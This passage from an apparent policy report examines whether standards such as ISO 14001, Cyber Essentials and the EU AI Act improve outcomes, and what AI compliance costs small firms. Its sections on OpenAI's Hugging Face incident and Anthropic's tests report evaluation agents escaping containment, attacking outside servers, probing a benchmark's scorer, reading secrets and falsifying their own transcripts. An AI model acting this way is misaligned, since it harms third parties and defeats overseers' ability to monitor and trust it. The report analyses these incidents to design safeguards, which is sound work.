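The results for ISO 14001 are weaker. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compares 66 certified Swedish manufacturers with 50 uncertified ones over 12 years. To allow for selection, it accounts for how fast each firm was improving before certification. In six environmental areas, the change in the rate of improvement showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Certified firms seemed to do better on energy and waste, and uncertified ones on air emissions. With only 116 firms, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

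German manufacturers in EMAS, a more demanding EU scheme with annual public reports, did not reduce their carbon intensity more than similar firms did either. Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016) found in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance* that the standard's effect on pollution varies by country and type of environmental impact. They also warn that a common statistical correction for selection may be insufficient.

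National figures look more favourable. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), published by the Estonian standards body EVS, reports preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada in which a 1% increase in certificates was associated with 0.14% lower emissions per unit of GDP. But countries with many certificates may also have stricter pollution laws or cleaner power stations, and both organisations have an interest in showing that standards work.

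The difference between the two standards may come from what they ask firms to improve. OHSAS 18001 concerns injuries and illness, which American employers have to record anyway. ISO 14001 lets each firm decide which environmental effects matter most and set its own targets, so one firm may reduce waste while another works on noise. Like ISO 14001, the draft AI standards let developers choose many of their own criteria.

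### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the government launched in 2014, prescribes five groups of technical measures, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. According to DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, organisations at the basic level assess themselves and a certifier verifies the assessment. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also examines a sample of the organisation's systems.

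The UK's cybersecurity minister said in a 2024 government speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. An earlier official figure was 80% fewer claims. CyberSmart, which sells certification, says in *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) that the earlier figure compared certified organisations with uncertified ones holding the same insurance policy.

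Comparing organisations with the same policy accounts for differences in cover, but the organisations may still differ in other ways. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. Such a small minority probably takes security more seriously than most. Many certifiers also include free insurance, and a firm that didn't choose its policy may be less likely to claim on it.

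Suppose uncertified organisations make 100 claims, certified ones make 20, and organisations as careful as the certified ones would make 50 without a certificate. The certificate has then reduced claims by 60%, although the gap between the two groups is 80%. Selection could explain the whole gap only if certified organisations already made a fifth as many claims as the others before certification. That seems unlikely, so the scheme probably helps, but these figures don't show by how much.

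A mandatory standard would also apply to firms that never wanted a certificate. These firms might benefit more than those that certify voluntarily, because their practices are worse to begin with, or less, because they do only the minimum. Studies of voluntary certification can't show which is more likely.

### PIP, a certified maker of fraudulent implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold CE-marked breast implants for more than a decade. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified its quality system. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before assessors arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

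TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt* (2017). It did not examine the company's business records or have the implants inspected. Invoices might have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

The Court held that the rules at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits, with product tests, at least once every five years.

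The same fraud would be easier with software, because a developer could submit one version of a face recognition system for assessment and sell another without having to hide any physical materials.

### When compliance went with better outcomes

The benefit was clearest where people could count the harm. Managers and researchers can use injury records to check whether a safety programme is working. New York's auditors could compare selection rates but could not count the suitable candidates a tool had rejected.

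California provides stronger evidence for unannounced checks than the PIP case does, because it chose some workplaces for safety inspections at random. Random choice largely removes selection bias, since neither the firm nor the inspector decides who gets a visit. ISHN's *Study*, an article in a safety magazine, calls the research the first evaluation of a "clinical trial" of such inspections. The researchers compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

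Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a trial with the state regulator, which assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the auditors' independence and how much to the repeat measurements.

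The effect of penalties is harder to isolate. New York's fines could reach $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but they led to few published audits while enforcement was rare.

AI systems under the EU's rules meet these conditions only in part:

| Condition | Hiring tool, assessed by its developer | Face recognition, assessed by a notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Partly: selection rates are visible, but wrongly rejected candidates mostly aren't | Largely: testers can count false matches |
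| Unannounced checks | Authorities may make them, but the Act sets no minimum number | The same, plus periodic audits that need not be a surprise |
| Independent assessor | No | Partly: the developer usually chooses and always pays |
| Penalties | Yes, if an authority finds the breach | Yes, and the developer can also lose its certificate |

Standards bodies can directly improve only the first of these, by specifying what developers must measure. The rest depends on the law and on how authorities use it. EU product law already lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, a power that suits software well. An authority could pose as an employer, buy access to the ranking tool and submit pairs of applications that differ only in age. The firm would have no chance to prepare a special version for the test.

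The AI Act's maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for small firms it is the lower of the two. If the ranking firm, with its 30 people, has a turnover of €4 million, its fine cannot exceed €120,000. With a 2% chance of being caught each year, its expected fine is at most €2,400 a year, which is probably less than a careful bias test costs. An order to withdraw the tool would be a much greater threat, since the firm may have nothing else to sell.

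## Can standards keep up with general-purpose models and agents?

An undercover buyer can test the ranking tool because its purpose is clear, but a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no single purpose. Developers increasingly run these models as agents on long tasks. The standards JTC 21 is writing focus on high-risk systems, according to the European Commission, so developers of general-purpose models need something else to follow.

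### Why the high-risk standards fit poorly

The ranking firm can list the file types and jobs its tool should handle and test the tool on them, but the developer of a language model cannot write such a list, because its customers may use the model for tax advice, programming or bedtime stories.

Agents add another difficulty, because small errors accumulate. Suppose the ranking firm sells an agent that finds candidates, writes to them and books interviews. If the task takes 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes the whole task without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), which a test of single steps would not show.

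There is no agreed test for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to measure an AI system's tendency to resist or escape human control. Companies publish scores on benchmarks meant to detect such tendencies, but it is hard to tell whether models score well only because training taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

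Writing a standard also takes much longer than replacing a model. The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023 and cited the first one 41 months later. A company that releases a model every four months would have released ten in that time.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. All developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

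A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, the chairs of the safety chapter say the Commission appointed them nine months before they finished. Their names are on the chapter's cover, while JTC 21 does not publish who employs its experts.

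OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Under the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer has to:

- write a framework for assessing risks and deciding which are acceptable
- examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation
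- send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release
- have independent outsiders evaluate the model, with some exceptions
- protect the model against thieves and insiders, and against attempts by the model to copy itself elsewhere
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm

Each developer sets its own level of acceptable risk, as the ranking firm does with its failure limit. Two companies could therefore both comply with the Code even if one company's model is much more dangerous than the other's.

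The Code is legally weaker than a harmonised standard because it carries no presumption of conformity. Signing still has practical value, because the AI Office can check the company against a known set of commitments. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission. The Act lets developers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is available, but the current request to CEN and CENELEC doesn't include one for general-purpose models.

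The Commission could not enforce any of these duties in the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models released before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027.

### NIST and California

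The United States has no federal equivalent of the Code, although several bills are before Congress. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards for agents in early 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page, the agency organises technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and promotes open protocols, which are shared rules that let agents from different companies work together. The initiative also aims to secure "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". It relies on industry to lead the work, and compliance will be voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

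California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The law doesn't select a standard or require a particular result. A company could cite ISO/IEC 42001 and explain that it found no recognised standard for containing agents, which would inform the public without making the agents any safer.

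### What happened at OpenAI in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged messages through a shared service for installing software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

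OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

A standard could have required a containment trial before the evaluation. Suppose OpenAI had tested 3,000 agents, each alone, and none had found a way out. By the 3/n rule, the true escape rate could still have been 0.1%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. At that rate, 20,000 agents would produce about 20 escapes, and the actual risk would be higher because an agent that found a way out could share it with the others. A useful standard would therefore need to require a test of the whole setup, including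 shared services, with many agents running at once.

It would also need a rule for when to suspend evaluations. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. If a standard had required OpenAI to suspend such evaluations until it had closed the route and repeated the containment test, the company would have had to act then.

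On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using a message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. More monitoring might not have changed that decision, but a standard could have specified which alerts stop a run automatically and who may restart it.

The investigation also showed that such a standard would have to protect its evidence from tampering by agents. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts so that the transcript showed a different command from the one they ran. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. A partial remedy, already used in computer security, is to copy logs immediately to a separate system that the monitored software cannot alter. The draft logging standards for high-risk systems are also relevant, because a log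 is of little use if the system can rewrite it.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue that the law should require more information sharing. Under SB 53, an incident is "critical" mainly if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack that copied code and injured nobody might therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

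The EU's AI Act is also not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before developers have to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code calls for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Euractiv reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but filed no formal report on a later discovery known as the RubyGems incident. A standard could settle many cases with a simple rule, such as requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission already provides a form, and filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

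A standard could also set how much outside investigators get to see. OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, which began on 26 June. This excluded the late-May warning, which the public knows about only from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The investigation was still serious, since the investigators took no payment and OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But someone writing a containment standard would most want an independent account of the earlier warning.

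### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more ordinary containment failure. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents, all during cybersecurity tests that the same partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

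Preventing this requires no new science. Before each test, a program inside the test environment could try to connect to several outside addresses and cancel the run if any connection succeeded. The quality-management standard for high-risk systems already has clauses on checking suppliers, which would suit a company that buys tests from a partner.

If a standard had required developers to record what network access the model actually had in every test, the incidents would also have been easier to find, because Anthropic could have started with a much shorter list of transcripts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and found the fourth incident, from January, only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely.

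### Does the AI Act cover a test inside a laboratory?

The AI Office sent both companies requests for information about these incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Formal cases could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

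Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Some argue that its research exemption covers testing, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The wording gives them a good basis, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Most of the agents' work at OpenAI came from an unreleased model.

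The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. That word would have little effect if the duty never applied to development work. The Commission can also point out that the research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an escape from a laboratory would hardly count.

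*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The mix of models probably matters, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. If every agent had run on the unreleased model, OpenAI might not have had to report the same attack with the same damage.

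A standard has legal effect only as far as the duties it supports. If a court held that the Act doesn't apply to internal tests, a company could ignore even an excellent containment standard from CEN and CENELEC during those tests. To close this gap, legislators would have to extend the law to models under development, or companies would have to accept the standard voluntarily or by contract.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

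METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and led the Hugging Face investigation, also reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend, a problem known as misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

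The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, although it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

A written standard could have improved parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report says, for example, that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". A standard could require a company to state what probability that phrase stands for and what finding would change its mind. It could also require companies to test their monitoring with planted cases. If staff hid 200 examples of sabotage among ordinary transcripts and the monitor found 150, the report would have to give the 75% detection rate and describe the 50 misses.

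A standard could also cover what companies leave out of their published evidence. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to keep details of its defences secret, but a standard could require it to say whether the withheld evidence weakens a published conclusion, and to let an outside reviewer confirm this.

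None of these clauses would have made the evidence adequate. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of them. Researchers have not yet found a reliable remedy, so a standard cannot prescribe one.

### Too early, or overdue?

Cotra thinks that shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, will probably be needed to keep the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. But she argues that the prerequisites are missing, because companies' claims about safety are too vague to verify and outsiders don't know in enough detail what each company does or how well it works. She therefore wants companies and independent investigators to publish far more evidence first.

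A premature standard could do damage if it carried a presumption of conformity. Suppose the Commission cited a standard that used a benchmark to measure misalignment, and developers then trained models to score well on it without making them safer. An authority would have to prove that a company with a good score had broken the law. Even a quick revision could take about a year, since EN 18286 took that long from public enquiry to citation, and companies would have little reason to pay for better tests in the meantime.

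This objection is much weaker for reporting, security and record-keeping. A rule requiring companies to report a break-in within five days will not become obsolete when the next model appears. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

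| Subject | What a standard could require now | What still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A clear threshold, deadlines and a common form | Why training produced the behaviour |
| Containment | Network checks before each run, separate credentials and a rule for stopping | How to contain a model that can find security flaws unknown to anyone |
| Monitoring | Logs the model cannot alter, and detection rates on planted cases | How much misbehaviour goes unnoticed |
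| Evaluation records | The model version, tools, network access and all results, including failures | Whether good behaviour in a test continues outside it |

The measures in the middle column would also help produce the evidence that Cotra finds lacking. If companies recorded tests and incidents in the same way, researchers could compare the records and learn which safeguards work. Her argument is a good reason to delay setting pass marks for misalignment, but it also supports common rules on records.

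A company could still present compliance with the easy parts as proof that its model is safe. Standards bodies could reduce this risk by putting the settled procedures in a standard and the experimental tests in a technical report. Developers could then use the tests and publish the results, but a good score would not give them a presumption of conformity.

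## What help do developers need to comply?

Large AI companies can hire specialists to follow new standards as they appear. The ranking firm has 30 people, most of whom build or sell the tool, so every new procedure takes time away from the product.

### What 23 organisations expected

For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that intended to follow the AI Act standards. The interviews took place in early 2025, before any of the standards existed. The organisations had between 5 and about 4,000 employees, in fields such as healthcare, finance, law and manufacturing. The study calls them "leading" organisations and names several, including the model developer Mistral, so they were probably not chosen at random. Kilian and Ebel worked for CertifAI, which sells AI testing, and Kilian was also on the board of the German AI Association. The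 interviews are good evidence of what worries such companies but weak evidence of average costs.

Developers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20% of their founders' or managers' time. One medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. These figures come from different companies, so their sum is not the cost to any one firm. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* lists three of them side by side, which could suggest that one firm pays all three.

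Most of the companies said a single standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, typically takes 12 months to implement, even with outside help. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI website, gives 6 to 12 months. Companies that already followed medical device rules were more confident about the deadline.

Many interviewees also didn't know what evidence would be enough to show compliance. One manufacturer could document how it had built its system but was unsure which validation methods an authority would accept. Overlapping laws added to the uncertainty. A healthcare company knew that medical device law covered its imaging tools but was less certain about the rules once it added language processing. A legal technology start-up had to reconcile logging duties with professional secrecy laws that differ between countries.

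The EU has since acted on some of the study's recommendations:

| Recommendation in March 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Postpone the high-risk duties by at least 12 months | Done: 16 months for hiring tools, 12 for AI in regulated products |
| Cut the roughly 35 planned standards drastically | Little sign of this: JTC 21 has split one draft into five parts |
| Make standards and drafts free | Free access covers only cited standards |
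| Set target levels instead of prescribing processes | The only cited standard is about processes |
| Align the standards with sector rules | The Commission can now remove some duplicate requirements |

The postponement gives firms the time they need only if the standards are published early enough. EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal about 13 months before the duties for hiring tools begin, slightly longer than the interviewees said they needed. For the risk management standard, the gap will probably be three to seven months.

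The European Parliament and Council let the Commission limit AI Act requirements when a product's own law already gives equal protection. They also want standards that combine the two sets of rules. This should help makers of medical devices but not makers of hiring tools, because no product law covers those tools. For the ranking firm, the AI Act overlaps mainly with data protection law, and the 2026 amendment leaves that overlap mostly to guidance.

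### A budget for the ranking firm

The budget below is illustrative. It takes the cost of a compliance officer and the share of management time from the interviews, and assumes a manager costs €120,000 a year. It values testing labour at €40 an hour, the approximation for information services in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Standards usually cost €100 to €300 each, according to Kilian and colleagues, and DIN charged €143.40 for the 55-page draft of EN 18286.

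| First-year cost | No quality system yet | Quality system already running |
|---|---|---|
| Ten standards at €200 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Compliance officer | €100,000 (full-time) | €50,000 (half-time) |
| Management time | €24,000 (20%) | €12,000 (10%) |
| Testing, 500 hours | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Outside assessment | None required | None required |
| **Total** | **€146,000** | **€84,000** |
| Share of a €4 million turnover | 3.7% | 2.1% |

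Staff time is the largest cost in both columns. Even having a second recruiter check 400 training labels, at five minutes each, takes 33 hours. A face recognition developer that needs a notified body would also have to pay for that assessment. If it cost €200,000, as the medical technology company expected for its own certification, it would more than double the larger total.

### Why the published estimates differ so much

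Many of the competing figures go back to one study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the Commission. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of a completely new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it.

In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, Mueller estimated that the Act would cost a small or mid-sized firm up to €400,000. CEPS thinks the Center probably reached this figure by adding a year's maintenance to the highest set-up cost, which gives €401,400. CEPS objected that only a firm with no quality system would pay the full amount.

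The Commission left this cost out of its 2021 impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff argued that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such systems. The assessment estimated that the duties on documentation and user information would cost about €8,000 per AI system. The official €8,000 and the critics' €400,000 differ by a factor of 50 mainly because they cover different costs.

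If the ranking firm has no quality system, the higher figures are the better guide to its costs. Under the budget above, it would spend about €434,000 over three years, assuming it buys the standards only once. CEPS's figures give €336,000 to €473,000 over the same period if maintenance starts in the second year. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same work, but both are far above €8,000.

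The critics' estimate for the whole economy is much less convincing. CEPS estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI system whose developer met none of the requirements beforehand. The Center appears to have applied that 17% to all AI investment, although CEPS assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. A tenth of the estimated €31 billion over five years is €620 million a year, close to the top of the Commission's range of €200 million to €600 million, which includes verification.

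The share of AI systems that are high-risk is still disputed. The Commission expected 5 to 15%. Kilian and colleagues cite one survey that classified at least 18% of 106 systems as high-risk and another that found 33% for 113 companies. If a third of all systems were high-risk, the annual cost would be about €2 billion.

### What each kind of support is worth

**Free standards** would save the ranking firm about €2,000, or 1.4% of its larger budget. The firm could also find out which standards it needs without buying them first. Kilian and colleagues also want free access to the documents that a standard refers to, which matters because the logging draft depends on three others.

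**Simplified documentation** saves a similar amount. The Commission estimates that it saves €2,000 per system, a quarter of the €8,000, for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized firm. The 2026 amendment extended this relief from smaller firms to small mid-caps. The limits are 750 employees and €150 million in turnover, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) by ACT, a trade group for app developers. The German AI Association supported the change because such companies face the same difficulties with compliance and raising capital as smaller ones (KIBV, 2026).

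The Commission expected 1,250 companies to save a total of €2.5 million a year, but its stated assumptions give a smaller result. It starts with 38,000 small mid-caps and assumes that 41% use AI, a third of those develop it, and a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems. That makes about 520 companies and savings of about €1 million a year. The calculation gives roughly 1,250 companies only if it leaves out the 41%.

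**Simplified quality management** could be worth much more to the ranking firm. Until 2026 only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could use it. The amendment opened it to all small and medium-sized firms. The Commission estimated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit, but did not estimate the saving per firm. If simplification cut the cost of a new quality management system by a quarter, as the Commission assumes for documentation, the firm would save €48,000 to €83,000. But the firm needs to know which elements it may simplify, and that depends on guidelines that the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists as planned. Many of the substantive requirements also still apply, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out.

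Guidance addresses the problem small firms mention most, which is uncertainty about which rules apply to them. In a Commission consultation of small and medium-sized firms in autumn 2025, 30% reported this uncertainty, 18% had trouble getting standards, guidance or tools, and only 12% mentioned a lack of resources. The Commission now runs a help desk and a website that collects the rules and guidance. In a separate survey of companies that had pledged to apply parts of the Act early, 72% called such a website the most helpful thing the Commission could provide. The survey shows demand for the site, but not whether it has saved anyone time. ACT wanted more templates and practical tools, and says the 2026 reform mostly changed the legal text instead.

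Guidance is most useful when it settles a question that a firm would otherwise take to a lawyer. An example showing that a monthly update of a hiring tool is not a "substantial modification" could save the firm from needing a legal opinion every time it retrains the tool, while a general reminder to assess each change carefully would not.

**Regulatory sandboxes** let a firm develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The ranking firm could show the authority its bias test, learn that the sample of older applicants is too small, and correct this before launch. Under the Act, authorities don't fine firms that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though the firms remain liable for harm. Sandboxes are the only support on the list that gives a firm an authority's view of its product before launch.

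The 2026 amendment allows the Commission's AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies. This sandbox covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, so the ranking firm would have to use a national one. The Commission planned the EU sandbox for 2028, after the duties for hiring tools begin, and ACT says the entry requirements are not yet fully specified. The amendment also lets developers of AI in regulated products test it in real-world conditions outside sandboxes, which developers of hiring tools could already do.

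Public testing facilities give companies access to equipment and realistic settings. The EU helps fund such facilities for AI in manufacturing, healthcare, farming and cities. A maker of surgical robots may save a lot of money by using one of these sites. A firm that ranks job applicants mostly needs job applications and people to assess them, which the facilities were not built to supply.

**Open-source tools** can reduce the 500 hours of testing. Free software such as Fairlearn calculates selection rates and error rates for each group, so the firm doesn't have to write that code. It still has to choose the measure and obtain suitable data, which take more judgement. The German standards bodies DIN and DKE are working on machine-readable standards, so that software could extract the requirements and run some of the tests automatically. Automatic testing would work for a fixed numerical limit,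 but not for a clause that requires the developer to set an "appropriate" one.

### Do standards favour large firms?

The European Commission's *Understanding standardisation AI Act* argues that harmonised standards offer legal certainty and reduce the risk of legal challenges. The Commission surveyed companies on how much more compliance would cost without these standards, and estimated an average increase of 34%.

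That estimate is shaky. Of the companies that answered, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50 to 80%, and 27% expected 20 to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if these companies are counted as zero, and about 57% if they are left out. The exact percentages are consistent with 15 or 30 responses, so only 9 or 18 companies gave a figure. Nearly half of the survey's participants had more than 750 employees.

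If the range of 34 to 57% is roughly right, a full set of cited standards would save the ranking firm €50,000 to €83,000 a year, many times the price of the documents.

Large firms still have an advantage because they can spread fixed costs. If a competitor with a turnover of €400 million spends ten times as much on compliance as the ranking firm, it spends 0.37% of its turnover, compared with 3.7% for the ranking firm. The share can be even smaller for developers of very large models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a strict earlier draft of the Act at 0.07 to 1.34% of the total investment in a model.

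But the large competitor would have this advantage without standards too. If costs rose by 34% for both companies, the ranking firm would pay 4.9% of its turnover and the competitor 0.49%, so the gap would widen. In practice, the competitor's costs would probably rise by less, since it has its own lawyers.

The objection that large firms shape the text is harder to answer. Few of the companies in the interview study actively helped write standards, and several described the discussions as "one-sided". Participants also learn what a standard will require long before it appears, so they can prepare earlier. The EU pays for some small-business representation, but Kilian and colleagues consider the funding for experts insufficient, citing StandICT.eu, which had €2.925 million for nine rounds of grants over two years.

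A single requirement can determine whether a standard helps a small firm. Suppose a standard required someone outside the development team to approve every test. The large competitor already employs such a person, but if the ranking firm had to hire one for €100,000 a year, the standard would cost it more than it saved. The firm could legally choose another method, but Kilian and colleagues warn that authorities may treat any departure from a standard as a sign of non-compliance, as they have under product safety law.

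With the law in place, a small firm is probably better off with a clear standard than without one, as long as the requirements suit its size. JTC 21 could test whether they do during each public enquiry by asking a few firms of 10 to 50 people to apply the draft and record the hours each clause takes.

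## Should AI standards be mandatory, and who should write them?

A clear standard would save the ranking firm money, but it need not come from CEN and CENELEC or work through a presumption of conformity. A government can also write the requirements itself, publish a voluntary framework, leave the matter to the courts, or require developers to get approval before release. Each approach has supporters and has either been put into practice or proposed in a bill.

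### A presumption for those who follow the standard

Supporters of the EU's model argue that the people who build AI systems know best which tests work. When they agree on a text, authorities in every member state can apply it, and a company with a better method can still use that instead. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers' federations, says consensus and technical excellence have made the system a foundation of European industrial policy.

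Industry also argues that the law doesn't work without standards. *AI omnibus* (February 2026), a paper from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, said compliance was not realistic while harmonised standards, guidance and some national authorities were missing. That is a fair description for a firm of 30 people. It is a good reason to write detailed requirements, but it doesn't show that private standards bodies should write them.

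The EU could also make standards mandatory. *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) summarises a March 2026 hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body. Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, said at the hearing that EU law may in certain cases make a standard mandatory by referring to it directly. This would suit a file format for marking AI-generated images, because the marks are useful only if everyone's software can read them. It would suit a bias test less well, because if the AI Act named one test for hiring tools and researchers then found a better one, a firm that ranks job applicants would have to keep running the old test until legislators changed the reference.

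### Rules that the state writes itself

The case for state-written rules is that a government is accountable for them and can make them exact. China's mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, took effect in September 2025. The text of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side, so an image of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels needs letters at least 50 pixels high. A video must show its label for at least two seconds. An inspector can check either rule quickly, and developers cannot set their own thresholds.

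China has also set numerical requirements for training data, which European drafters have found much harder to do. Under a 2024 technical document from its national cybersecurity standards committee, developers of public chatbots must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must pass. Unacceptable content includes political material that the government bans, as well as discrimination and violence. A state can use equally precise tests for safety and for censorship, so the democratic argument for this model applies only where voters can remove the people in charge.

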